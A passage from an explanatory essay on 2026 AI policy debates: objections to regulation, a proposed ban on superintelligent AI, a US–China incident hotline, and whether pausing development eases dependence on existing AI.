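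Sacks objected that large companies could absorb the cost of these rules and small ones couldn't. Safety advocates replied that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). VandeHei and Allen also report that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before each new step. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

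A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until federal rules were in place. This addresses the complaint that pacing AI development is too weak, but the bill wouldn't bind China, which Sacks thinks is very unlikely to join a global agreement. The US and Chinese governments have taken one small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could help build trust, but it wouldn't let either government inspect the other's data centres.

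Pacing would slow the arrival of new models without reducing dependence on the ones people already use. During a 90-day wait, a hospital could still dismiss the last staff who know how to work without AI. The wait would ease Collingridge's dilemma only if people used the time to find out how each generation of AI was affecting them, and kept the old methods going until they knew.
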